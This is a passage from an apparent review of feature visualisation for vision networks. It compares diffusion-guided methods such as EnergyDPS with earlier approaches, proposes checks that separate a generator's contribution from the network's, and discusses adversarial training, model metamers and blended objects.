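where x₀ is a photograph and aᵢ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as i increases. When aᵢ is 0.25, for example, the photograph is at half its normal contrast and the noise is at 87% of full strength. To make a visualisation, EnergyDPS works backwards from the noisiest level:

1. Start with an image of pure static.
2. Ask the diffusion model for its best estimate of the clean image hidden in the current image xᵢ. Call this estimate x̂.
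3. Blend xᵢ with x̂ and add a little fresh noise, which gives a slightly cleaner image.
4. Run the studied network on x̂ and compute how the unit's activation would change with each pixel of xᵢ.
5. Add a multiple of this gradient to the image from step 3, and return to step 2 with the result. Stop when no noise remains.

Steps 1 to 3 are ordinary diffusion sampling and on their own would produce a random picture in the style of the training photographs. Steps 4 and 5 push the picture towards images that excite the unit. Like the Plug and Play rule, each round combines realism, activation and noise, and uses a denoiser to find the direction of greater realism. But here the noise has its full strength and shrinks on a fixed schedule, and the search is over pixels instead of codes. Small changes made early affect the whole composition, while later ones affect only detail.

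The studied network takes the estimate x̂ as input because it was trained on clean images and would respond unpredictably to noise. The diffusion model's weights do not change, so the same model works for any unit in any network that accepts its images. Zhou and colleagues used a model trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, without class labels or text.

EnergyDPS samples only approximately from the tilted distribution, p(x)exp(βs(x))/Z(β). Early in sampling, many clean images are compatible with the static, and x̂ is a blurred average of them. If a bird on the left and a bird on the right are equally likely, the estimate may contain two faint birds, and the unit may respond less to this mixture than to either picture. An exact method would average exp(βs) over the possible clean images, but that would take far too long. The diffusion model also only approximates the distribution of photographs.

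When the activation rises above a chosen cap, the program skips step 5 for that round. This safeguard prevents a few extreme images, but it is another departure from the theory. The tilted distribution has no such cap, so the generated images probably vary less in activation than images drawn from that distribution would.

### Image quality at similar activation

Zhou and colleagues also measured the image quality of EnergyDPS, MACO and DiffExplainer on the 100 DINOv3 features that people rated, again at similar activation. They used two no-reference scores, QualiCLIP and NRQM, for which higher is better. QualiCLIP is based on CLIP, and NRQM was trained on people's ratings of enlarged photographs. The table also gives the time and memory each method needed per image on one H100 GPU.

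| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 48 s | 7.8 GB |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 217 s | 26.5 GB |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 96 s | 14.6 GB |

EnergyDPS had the best average on both scores, but the two scores rank the other methods differently. MACO is clearly ahead of DiffExplainer on QualiCLIP, while on NRQM DiffExplainer is far ahead of MACO and almost level with EnergyDPS. The results are averages without error bars, so the difference between 6.75 and 6.78 on NRQM means little. EnergyDPS's large lead on QualiCLIP is more convincing, and it fits the higher ratings that people gave its images.

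EnergyDPS's lead over MACO also depends on the layer. The main comparison used features from layer 20 of one stage of the network. At layer 5, EnergyDPS scored 0.719 on QualiCLIP and MACO scored 0.444. At layer 25, they scored 0.428 and 0.427, although EnergyDPS still scored higher on NRQM, by 7.87 to 4.46. One possible reason is that later features respond to more complex combinations, which are harder for the diffusion model to draw, but a comparison of three layers can't establish that.

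Zhou and colleagues did not score real photographs, so these numbers rank the methods but don't show how much of the realism gap remains. Quality scores also don't measure whether the content is relevant. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. Its images scored 0.479 on QualiCLIP and 6.74 on NRQM, worse than with the ImageNet model but still better than MACO on both. A model trained only on faces is poorly suited to drawing tennis courts or wings, yet its output looks polished enough to score well. The scores therefore don't show how much of a realistic image comes from the studied network.

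An image generator does not by itself give every unit's visualisations a clear subject. Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS to visualise 100 neurons and 100 features, and asked GPT-5.4 to rate how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. With the same generator, the features averaged 2.90 out of 4 and the neurons 2.24. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to superposition, but they tested only one network and used only one AI rater.

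EnergyDPS takes twice as long as MACO and uses nearly twice the memory, because each step runs both the diffusion model and the studied network and then computes a gradient through both. It was faster than DiffExplainer in this test, but the time per image can be misleading because DiffExplainer takes most of its time to find a prompt and can then generate more images from it quickly. DEXTER, which works similarly, needs about ten minutes to find its words and then about 15 seconds to generate 100 images and write a report on them. EnergyDPS has to repeat the whole process for each image, so a prompt method could be faster for a large set of images of one unit, provided that a suitable prompt exists.

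### Visualising features inside a diffusion model

In all these methods, the generator is separate from the network under study. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) studies the generator itself. It visualises sparse autoencoder features in one layer of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles.

A diffusion model's features can play different roles at different stages of noise removal. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore first find up to three stages at which a feature is most often among the strongest. For each stage, they then:

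1. Generate a starting image while artificially strengthening the feature inside the model, a technique known as steering.
2. Compress that image into a latent.
3. Run the latent through the model at the chosen stage, and adjust it to raise the feature's activation.
4. Repeat step 3 for 100 rounds, and decode the latent into an image.

The optimised image shows what makes a feature respond, which can differ considerably from what the feature causes the model to draw when steered. Steering one feature gave mostly uniform grey-blue images, but its optimised images clearly showed a human figure, as did the training pictures that activated it most. The optimised images of another feature showed colourful strokes running from top left to bottom right. The training pictures that activated it shared no object, only a composition along the same diagonal, which would be easy to overlook without the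 visualisation.

The generator contributes less realism here than in EnergyDPS. It provides the starting image, but step 3 can then change the latent freely. Without the starting image, every visualisation Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested collapsed into high-frequency noise. They also needed familiar regularisers, such as random shifts and weaker high frequencies, and a penalty on latent values beyond ±3. The decoder rarely received such values in training and turns them into oversaturated colours. The penalty serves much the same purpose as the limits on the fc6 code in 2016.

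The evidence is a selection of examples that Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged by eye, without a realism score or a test of what viewers learn. The images also pushed the diagonal feature to activations of 7 to 10.6, although its maximum in normal use was about 3 to 4. Using the studied network as its own generator avoids the need for a second image model, but it does not keep activations within the network's normal range.

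## Separating the generator's contribution from the network's

A generator trained on photographs adds whatever usually appears with the things it draws, such as a lawn and soft lighting around an animal's fur. The finished picture doesn't show whether the unit responds to the fur, the lawn or the lighting.

Fel and colleagues left generators out of their benchmark because a generator trained on photographs would get a good FID regardless of what the unit responds to.

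Researchers who reconstruct what a person is looking at from recordings of brain activity have the same problem. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that genuine and spurious reconstructions look equally good when judged by realism. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of such research, cites an extreme case from *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), by Shirakawa and colleagues. Even randomised brain data gave convincing reconstructions when the experimenters generated many images and kept the best. Picking the best-looking visualisation from a large batch carries a similar risk.

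Leaving out the generator doesn't isolate the unit's contribution, because the picture then partly reflects the regulariser. For example, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that a total variation penalty makes images too smooth. Zhou and colleagues add that natural images are suitable for showing what DINOv3's features respond to, because DINOv3 learned from natural images.

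A generator's bias is more complicated than a regulariser's but easier to observe, because the generator can produce complete pictures without the unit.

### Five checks

Suppose a visualisation contains a branch, and we want to know whether the unit responds to branches. Each of these checks gives some evidence:

| Check | Result if the unit responds to branches | Result if the generator added the branch |
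|---|---|---|
| 1. Generate images with guidance off | Branches are much rarer | Branches are about as common |
| 2. Raise the guidance in steps | Branches become more common or prominent | Branches stay about the same |
| 3. Repeat with a second generator | Branches appear again | Only one generator draws branches |
| 4. Remove or alter the branch and measure the activation again | The activation falls clearly | The activation hardly changes |
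| 5. Compare with photographs at matched activation | Nearly all of them contain branches | Many of them have no branches |

The results can mislead, mainly because the contents of photographs are correlated.

### Turning the guidance off, then up

Zhou and colleagues increased the guidance for one DINOv3 feature, which seemed to respond to heart shapes. Its mean activation rose from 0.001 with guidance off to about 16 under the strongest guidance, and the kernel Inception distance from the generator's ordinary output grew as guidance increased. In a related test, they compared guided images with a reference image using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. This difference also grew with the activation.

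The unit therefore changes the pictures a great deal, but these distances don't show which elements it changes. Finding that out requires counting the elements, such as the courts and balls in the tennis example.

Counting can still give the wrong answer if the generator tends to draw two things together. Suppose a unit responds only to beaks. With guidance off, the generator draws beaks in 4% of images. It draws branches in 60% of the images with beaks and 5% of the others, so about 7% of all images have branches. If guidance raises the share with beaks to 95%, the share with branches rises to about 57%, roughly eight times as high, even though the unit doesn't respond to branches.

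Looking only at images with beaks can reveal this. If the unit ignores branches, and the sampler follows the tilted distribution closely, about 60% of those images should contain branches whether guidance is on or off. A clearly higher share with guidance on would suggest that branches also raise the activation. The comparison requires enough unguided images with beaks, which may be hard to get for a rare feature.

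For methods that search for a prompt, images from a plain prompt can serve as the comparison instead of unguided images. In the test by Carnemolla and colleagues, the class name alone did almost as well as the optimised words for some classes. When that happens, the search has added little to what the generator would have produced anyway.

In brain research, *BrainBits* (2024) recommends reporting a similar baseline, the score a reconstruction method gets when its images come from the generator's prior alone. That score was far higher than most people would expect, and most earlier studies had not reported it.

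### Using two generators

Zhou and colleagues ran a test with a generator trained only on faces and concluded that an explanation should be understood relative to the generator used to produce it. But they did not report whether the two generators' images had any content in common, which this check requires.

A neuroscience experiment comes much closer. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used two generators to search for the preferred images of neurons in macaque monkeys. DeePSim, the 2016 generator that draws from fc6 codes, produces images that tend to look like textures without whole objects. BigGAN draws realistic objects from 256 numbers. Compared with ImageNet photographs, BigGAN's images had an FID of about 10 and DeePSim's about 197.

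Neurons provide no gradient, so the search used an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Show the monkey a mixture of images from both generators, each for 100 milliseconds.
2. Record the firing rate at one site in the brain between 50 and 200 milliseconds after each image appears. Many sites pick up several neurons at once.
3. For each generator separately, use the firing rates to choose new codes.
4. Generate new images from these codes and repeat until the firing rate levels off.

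Wang and Ponce analysed 154 sessions from two monkeys. They counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its level in the first two rounds (p < 0.01).

| Brain area | Sessions | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, the first visual area of the cortex | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4, an intermediate area | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| PIT, a later area that responds to more complex shapes | 106 | 67 | 65 |

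BigGAN's first images already produced higher firing rates than DeePSim's, which left less room for improvement. But in V1 and V4, DeePSim's final images produced higher rates than BigGAN's. Using BigGAN alone would have produced realistic objects for V1, none of which drove the neurons significantly harder than the starting images.

The PIT results are more useful for separating the contributions, because the two generators reached the same activation. In the 61 PIT sessions where both searches succeeded, the final images from each generator produced on average 82% of the highest rate in the session. At one site, DeePSim drew a brown curved surface and BigGAN drew a bird-like creature on grass. Both images contained a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in BigGAN's. The grass and the rest of the bird probably came from BigGAN.

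Across all sessions, the two generators' images had less in common than this example suggests. Wang and Ponce used ResNet50 features to measure how similar the final images were. Pairs made for the same site scored 0.414 on average, compared with 0.397 for different sites. The difference is statistically significant but only about a fifth of the standard deviation among pairs. A score for whole images may miss a small common element, so they also compared the local features that best predicted each site's firing. The median correlation was 0.13 for the same site and close to 0 for different sites. This supports their view that the neurons respond to local features, but the overlap is modest.

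If the two generators' images have nothing in common, the result is also ambiguous, because the site may respond to several unrelated things and each generator may have found a different one. Wang and Ponce consider this possibility but think common local features fit their results better. Similar images don't rule out the generators' influence either, because both generators learned from ImageNet and may have picked up the same associations. The generators differ in design and training as well as realism, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Wang and Ponce still recommend using several generators, to avoid mistaking one generator's biases for a property of the neuron.

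The second method can work without a generator. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, trained a linear model to predict human brain responses from Inception V3's activations. They optimised images to maximise the predicted responses, using random transformations and a Fourier-based search. The images for face-selective areas contained eyes and mouths, which could not have come from a generator because none was used.

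Shinkle and Lescroart also showed the images to two people in a brain scanner. In each person, four of the five target regions responded more to the images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other. Although the method used no generator, the optimiser followed the gradients of Inception V3, so the images may partly reflect what that network learned from ImageNet.

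### Drift under text guidance

Some methods add a text description or a class to the objective, which gives the image another source of content. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect by adding a text score f(x), CLIP's measure of how well an image fits a prompt, to the tilted distribution:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x) + ηf(x)),

where η sets the weight of the text. Of two images with equal activation, the one that fits the text better now gains. If η is 0.5 and the text scores differ by 10, its relative probability grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 150.

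The prompt described a great white shark swimming underwater. Across four images, the text score rose from 4.2 to 10.1, 31.3 and 40.8, and the subject of the images changed substantially, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the text score with a reward for matching a reference image pixel by pixel, the results similarly came to resemble the reference more closely at roughly the same activation.

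As expected, a strong request for a shark changes the picture, but the activation didn't reflect the change. A viewer who saw only the last image and its high activation could easily conclude that the feature responds to sharks. The test is a small demonstration with a deliberately detailed prompt, so it doesn't show how much drift to expect from milder text guidance. Zhou and colleagues accept text or class guidance when the aim is to explain how a network performs a task, such as recognising a class, rather than what an internal feature responds to.

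### What prompts cannot express

Methods that search for a prompt can have a similar problem without any extra text score, because they can produce only the sets of images that some prompt describes. Zhou and colleagues prove a lower bound on what this costs. Let q be any set of images that a prompt can produce and that reaches the target activation, and let q_β be the tilted distribution that just reaches it. Then

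KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β).

The prompt's images must be further from natural images than the ideal images are, by at least the divergence between the prompt's images and the ideal ones. This follows from the identity we used to show that the tilted distribution is the closest one.

For example, suppose two independent numbers describe each natural image, one for how wing-like the shapes are and one for how much sky there is, each with a standard normal distribution. The unit responds only to wing-like shapes, and the target is a mean wing number of 2. The ideal distribution reaches this target and leaves the sky number unchanged, which gives a KL divergence of 2 nats from natural images. If every available prompt for wings, such as "a flying bird", raises both numbers equally, reaching the target gives a divergence of 4 nats. The extra 2 nats come from the added sky, which has no effect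 on the unit.

The theorem applies to any restricted set of images, so it doesn't show that the restriction is serious for prompts. If some prompt produces the ideal distribution, the restriction does no harm. The evidence that the restriction matters for internal features is mostly visual. Across 100 random features, Zhou and colleagues found that DiffExplainer's images often showed something different from the top photographs and from the images made by MACO and EnergyDPS. Those three sets resembled one another more.

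DiffExplainer's images reached nearly the same activation as the others, so the features did respond to them. These images may be unusual but genuine examples of what activates a feature. DEXTER's failure on the wing-like feature was more serious because its images barely activated the feature.

A user study by Carnemolla and colleagues hints at what text prompts lose. They asked 100 people to compare DEXTER's and DiffExplainer's images with heatmaps of the regions that mattered to a classifier. People preferred DEXTER for similarity of meaning and context, and DiffExplainer for similarity of shape, texture and colour. One would expect this if real words convey concepts well but lose visual detail that DiffExplainer's free vectors can keep.

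### Removing one element

Correlations between elements are less of a problem if one can change a single element and keep the rest of the image. If an image produces an activation of 16, and painting over the branch lowers it to 15.8 while painting over the beak lowers it to 3, the beak is clearly more important. Painting over other areas of the same size shows how much of a drop comes from the editing itself. If the image contains several beaks, all of them need to be painted over, because a unit that responds to the strongest match may not react to the loss of one.

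*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses a diffusion model to edit real photographs so that a neuron's activation rises or falls, and penalises changes to the main object. It adjusts the model's starting noise and a separate set of text vectors for each denoising step, so it is less restricted than searching for a single prompt.

For a ResNet50 neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand to the background and lowering it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the network's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed sharply. A neuron linked to "prairie chicken" gave the same result with dry grass. In these cases, the background was at least partly the network's contribution.

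The change in confidence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the neurons are in the layer just before the class scores and the network computes each score as a weighted sum of their activations. Any edit that changes an important neuron will therefore tend to change the score. It is more informative that a natural edit, such as removing sand, was enough to change the score. A stricter test would remove the sand with an editing program that has no access to the neuron, and then measure the neuron's activation.

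Augustin and colleagues also started from photographs of a fireboat and an alligator and maximised a direction in the activations that contributes to "great white shark". The surface of the water changed and the network switched its prediction to "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared. If the method had started from noise, the generator might well have added a shark, and a viewer would probably have attributed the prediction to it.

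Testing images on similar units can reveal finer differences. Augustin and colleagues visualised four neurons in another ImageNet classifier that all responded to some kind of water. Each neuron responded strongly to its own images but not to those made for the other three. The network therefore distinguished between kinds of water, though a viewer might have described all four sets of images as "water".

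### Comparing with photographs

Photographs that activate a unit as strongly as its visualisations do can help identify content that only the generator favours. If the visualisations all show birds on branches but photographs of flying birds activate the unit just as strongly, the branch isn't necessary for that activation. Low activations for photographs of empty branches would show that a branch isn't enough by itself.

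The four photographs per feature that Zhou and colleagues used are too few to separate the generator's contribution from the network's, because they may all contain the same background by chance. Even a large set can mislead if beaks and branches nearly always occur together, since the generator learned the same correlation from similar photographs. In that case, only removing the branch can separate its effect from the beak's.

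### Patterns the generator cannot draw

All five checks concern what appears in the images, so they can't identify a pattern that excites the unit but that the generator never produces.

Wang and Ponce's comparison suggests that realistic generators exclude such patterns. When they used the two generators to reconstruct random photographs, DeePSim was much more faithful, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the target was. They also used both generators to search for images that strongly activate units in convolutional networks. DeePSim's less realistic images produced higher average activations in every layer tested, including the class outputs, although the gap was smaller near the end of the network. This held for both gradient ascent and the evolutionary algorithm.

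If a search without a generator easily exceeds the highest activation a generator can reach, the images it finds are worth examining for patterns that the generator left out. The higher activation doesn't prove that those patterns affect how the network processes photographs.

Zhou and colleagues describe EnergyDPS as an approximation to an explanation people can understand, not a complete solution, because a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

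## What the remaining differences say about the network

Even when made without an image generator, feature visualisations tend to differ from photographs in four ways. They contain fine noise, repeat parts of an object without keeping its layout, include things that usually surround the object, and blend several objects into one. Any of these differences may show something about the network or be a by-product of the method.

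A visualisation alone rarely shows whether a remaining difference from natural images comes from the network or the visualisation method. To find out, one can change either the network or the method while keeping the other fixed, or edit photographs and measure the unit's activation on them.

| Difference | If it comes from the network | If it comes from the method | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency patterns | The unit responds to fine patterns that people overlook | The search leaves or exaggerates noise that hardly matters in photographs | Use the same method on an adversarially trained copy of the network; filter fine detail out of photographs and measure the activation |
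| Repeated parts and lost layout | Number and arrangement matter little to the unit | Averaging over positions rewards an image for filling the frame | Match a photograph's activations instead of maximising; rearrange photographs |
| Added context | The unit has learned that things occur together | The context comes from the photographs or the generator that guided the search | Remove the context from photographs and measure the activation |
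| Blended objects | The unit responds to unrelated things | One search mixes several views of the same kind of thing | Run separate searches from different groups of photographs; test each object alone |

Both explanations can be partly right. A unit may respond to fine stripes in photographs, and the search may then exaggerate them to a strength that no photograph has.

### High-frequency patterns and adversarial training

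A network can be very sensitive to a pattern that people overlook, because many tiny effects add up. Suppose a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, where each value is between 0 and 1 and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If every value moves by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the added pattern looks like random noise and is too faint for anyone to notice.

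Activation maximisation without a regulariser repeatedly adds this kind of pattern to the image. The static in the result, apart from whatever remains of the random starting image, is therefore evidence that the network really is sensitive to the pattern. But that sensitivity may matter little in ordinary use, because the pattern is rarely strong in photographs.

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to such changes. Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss L, a measure of the network's error on photographs x with labels y. Adversarial training minimises the loss that remains after the worst small change δ to each photograph:

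θ* = argmin E[max L(θ; x + δ, y)], with the maximum taken over all δ of length at most ε.

In each round, the program uses gradient ascent on the pixels to find a change within the limit that greatly increases the error. It then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right label despite the change.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared ResNet-50 networks with and without this training. Their main experiments used ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as "dog" and "fish", and the full set of 1,000 classes gave nearly identical results. Starting from noise or from photographs, they maximised individual activations in the second-to-last layer, with no regulariser or random transformations.

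The ordinary network's results looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image, while the adversarially trained network's results showed easily recognisable features. In the latter, different starting images led to the same feature for a given unit, and that feature was also visible in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Maximising a unit's activation, starting from a photograph, could add stripes or red limbs to whatever the photograph showed.

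Because the search was the same for both networks, the difference must come from the networks. This makes the experiment more informative than a comparison of two regularisers. Engstrom and colleagues also found their images much easier to recognise than regularised visualisations of ordinary networks, but the ordinary networks were GoogLeNet and VGG16, so the type of network changed as well. They judged all the visualisations by eye, without ratings or a realism score.

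A second experiment altered one photograph to bring its activations in the second-to-last layer close to those of an unrelated photograph, limited how much the pixels could change, and measured how close the activations came. A small change was enough in the ordinary network, but in the adversarially trained one the activations stayed far apart until the permitted change was much larger than the ε used in training, so training against tiny changes had evidently altered the network's response to large ones too.

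A clean visualisation of an adversarially trained network doesn't explain an ordinary network, because the two have learned different things. The adversarially trained network is also usually slightly less accurate on unaltered photographs. Comparing the two shows that ordinary training leaves a network sensitive to fine patterns, but not which of those patterns affect its decisions.

Later work partly explains why this training helps. In the example with 150,528 weights, the change of 5.9 is the step size multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is about 1,505. Training that penalises this sum discourages a network from relying on many tiny effects. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for two-layer networks, a penalty resembling adversarial training favours classifiers whose gradients are large for a few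 pixels and near zero elsewhere. The proof does not cover standard adversarial training or deep networks.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies the whole set of images that a network accepts as matching a description. Images sampled from CLIP's set for "a photo of a bedroom" all looked like noise, as did those for a string of random letters. In networks that better resisted adversarial changes, these sets had fewer dimensions, meaning there were fewer independent ways to alter an accepted image and keep it in the set. This would help explain why those networks produce cleaner visualisations, since a search has fewer unnatural ways to succeed.

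Some researchers now use these networks to measure what people see. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses them to define distances between images, citing earlier evidence that their gradients suppress high-frequency directions that people don't find important. But a network whose visualisations look natural to people can still process images differently from a brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from V4 and IT, two areas of the macaque visual cortex. Despite their different designs, the networks matched one another closely but diverged from the monkeys' neurons.

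Editing photographs is a more direct way to test a particular unit in an ordinary network. One can gradually blur the photographs that excite the unit and compare how quickly its activation falls with the fall for other units in the same layer. One can also add the visualisation's fine detail, faintly, to unrelated photographs. If neither edit has much effect, the fine detail shows only how the unit behaves under an extreme search. Repeating the visualisation on an untrained network would reveal any grids that come from the network's design rather than its training.

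### Repeated parts, lost layout and metamers

A visualisation full of flamingo necks might mean that the network's response doesn't depend on how many necks there are or where they are, or only that more necks give a higher score.

Many convolutional classifiers, including ResNet-50, average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions before computing the class scores. A channel that responds to necks therefore contributes more to the scores when necks fill the image. This reward for repetition is part of the network, so an explanation of the class output should include it. When visualising a hidden channel, however, the researcher chooses to maximise the average, and can remove the reward by maximising the activation at one position instead.

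Averaging can't be the only reason for repetition. AlexNet doesn't average before computing its class scores, yet its confidence in the 2014 fooling images often fell slightly when extra copies of a motif were removed. Researchers could test for the same effect without a visualisation by pasting a second flamingo into a photograph and measuring the change in the network's confidence.

VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, matches the activations of photographs instead of maximising a score, and its images contain fewer repeated parts. This is possible only because one neck and many necks produce different activations in the layers it matches, so those layers retain information about how many times a part appears. VITAL can't show whether they also retain layout, because it ignores positions when it compares activations.

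A fairer test of layout would match a photograph's activations position by position. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made such images, which they call model metamers. The name comes from vision research, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. To make a metamer for a photograph at a chosen layer:

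1. Run the photograph through the network and record the layer's activations, a.
2. Start with an image of random static, and record its activations, a′.
3. Change the pixels to reduce ‖a′ − a‖/‖a‖, the difference between the two sets of activations relative to the size of the original.
4. Repeat until the two sets nearly agree.

When a metamer matches a photograph's activations at one layer, the later layers match too, including the class output, but earlier layers can still differ. Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of random pairs of photographs matched each other, and only if the network gave it the same label as the original. Filling the frame with copies of a feature doesn't improve the match, because activations above the photograph's count as errors.

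People then sorted the images into 16 categories such as "bird" and "chair", so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In two experiments with 22 and 21 participants, covering ten networks, people recognised metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell almost to chance by the last layers. The networks still recognised these images as well as the original photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and participants' answers to them showed no reliable pattern.

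The reward for filling the frame can't explain these failures. They also don't support the idea that networks ignore only layout, since the metamers should then have contained recognisable parts in the wrong places. The metamers had lost far more than their layout, yet the networks responded to them as they did to the originals. But they don't show that a network would respond to a scrambled bird as it does to an intact one, because each search finds only one of the many images that match. Cutting photographs into tiles, shuffling the tiles and measuring the change in activation would test that directly.

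Feather and colleagues also tested several possible explanations:

- **Labels:** Networks trained without labels had the same problem.
- **Reliance on texture:** Training on pictures in altered artistic styles, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognise.
- **Lack of smoothness:** A total variation penalty made AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but they remained less recognisable than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet and nowhere near as recognisable as photographs.
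- **Sensitivity to small changes:** Adversarial training helped in every version they tried, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Even so, people recognised the late-layer metamers less well than photographs.

A regulariser can hide some of the noise in a feature visualisation, but it doesn't make an ordinary network respond like an adversarially trained one.

However, resistance to adversarial changes does not fully explain the improvement. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between this resistance and the recognisability of the metamers was 0.73, but most of that correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

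Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted adversarial changes about equally well, but one had much more recognisable metamers. That version removes high frequencies before each step that shrinks the image, while the other begins with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex. The shrinking steps also produce grid artefacts in gradients, so part of the noise in visualisations may come from a design fault that is fairly easy to correct.

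Metamers that people couldn't recognise were usually hard for other networks to recognise too. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that people and other networks don't. If so, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tried this by switching to a different network every ten steps, for 40,000 steps in total, matching a layer about 80% of the way through each network. Metamers from single networks were unrecognisable at that depth. A group of four convolutional networks (ConvNeXt, AlexNet and two ResNets) produced recognisable ones, but a group of four ordinary vision transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but scored low on recognisability.

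The results for convolutional networks suggest that much of the unnatural appearance is specific to each network. But Lukas and colleagues scored recognisability with classifiers, not people, and the transformer results show that natural appearance and recognisability do not always coincide. Using several networks also changes what the image explains, because it shows what they have in common and leaves out the quirks that someone auditing one network may want to find.

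### Added context

Objects in photographs have typical surroundings, and a network can learn to use them. But the photographs guiding a visualisation contain the same surroundings, so it is hard to tell whether surroundings in the visualisation come from the network or from those photographs.

Görgün and colleagues used relevance scores to find the three channels in ResNet50's last hidden layer that contributed most to each of several classes. For "zebra", the visualisations showed stripes and fur texture. For "pineapple", they showed groups of fruit. Many of the training photographs show pineapples in groups, and Görgün and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of overfitting.

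"Overfitting" may be too strong a word. It normally means learning something about the training photographs that doesn't hold for new ones. If new photographs also tend to show pineapples in piles, the association helps the network, though it could fail for a single pineapple growing in a field. "Learned co-occurrence" is a safer term until someone shows that the association causes errors.

The groups might also come from the method. VITAL builds the image of a hidden unit from the patches that activate it most. If the unit responds only to pineapple skin, but pineapples usually appear in piles, those patches will show piles.

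VITAL's relevance scores are meant to deal with this problem. In the earlier example of a unit that responds to ears, suppose the unit multiplies the ear channel's activation of 5 by 1 and the background channel's activation of 8 by 0. The channels then contribute 5 and 0, so weighting by relevance leaves out the background even though its channel is more active.

In a real network, several layers and many channels can lie between the matched activations and the unit, and the relevance scores are estimates. They make it less likely that the groups of fruit are incidental, but they can't rule it out. A direct test would measure the pineapple channels' activations for four kinds of photograph:

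| Photograph | If the unit responds to pineapples | If it responds to groups of fruit |
|---|---|---|
| One pineapple among other fruit | High | High |
| The same photograph with the other fruit painted over | High | Low |
| The same photograph with the pineapple painted over | Low | High |
| One pineapple on its plant | High | Low |

A unit may also need both, in which case only the first photograph would activate it strongly. Painting over an unimportant area of the same size would again serve as a control. These checks matter even for methods without a generator, since reference photographs can add context similarly.

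### Blended objects

A visualisation may combine objects that never appear together, or show one object from several angles and in several colours at once, even if the unit responds to a single, sensible category. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, give the example of a "grocery store" unit, which has to respond both to shopfronts and to rows of produce. An ordinary search does nothing to keep these apart, so it may put pieces of both in one image.

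Their method gives each kind of photograph its own search:

1. Run photographs that should activate the unit through the network, and record the activations in a late layer.
2. Group the photographs whose activations are similar.
3. Average the photographs nearest the centre of each group.
4. Start a separate search from each average.

For the grocery store, some searches produce images of shopfronts and others produce images of fruit and vegetables. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found that these images had more suitable colours and a more coherent overall structure than those from a single search. This supports the view that some of the blending comes from the method.

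The starting images complicate the interpretation, because an average of shopfronts already has the colours and rough layout of a shopfront. The researcher also chooses the number of groups, so asking for ten will produce ten images even if the unit responds to only two distinct kinds of image. Testing each object alone avoids both problems. If shopfronts and produce each excite the unit strongly on their own, the two don't have to appear together. If neither does, but photographs containing both do, the unit responds to the combination.

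Units that respond to unrelated objects are more puzzling. The best-known case is the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars, and the usual explanation is superposition. Cammarata, who helped find some of the original examples, now thinks that explanation is wrong for InceptionV1.

One piece of evidence was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron uses that combination. In improved versions of InceptionV1 covering a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks did not mix unrelated concepts. Their neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars.

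If this is right, many of the strange blends in older visualisations come from one unusually untidy network and are a poor guide to other networks. A good test would be to apply the same visualisation method to the original and improved versions of the network. If the network rather than the search is causing the blends, they should mostly disappear in the improved version.

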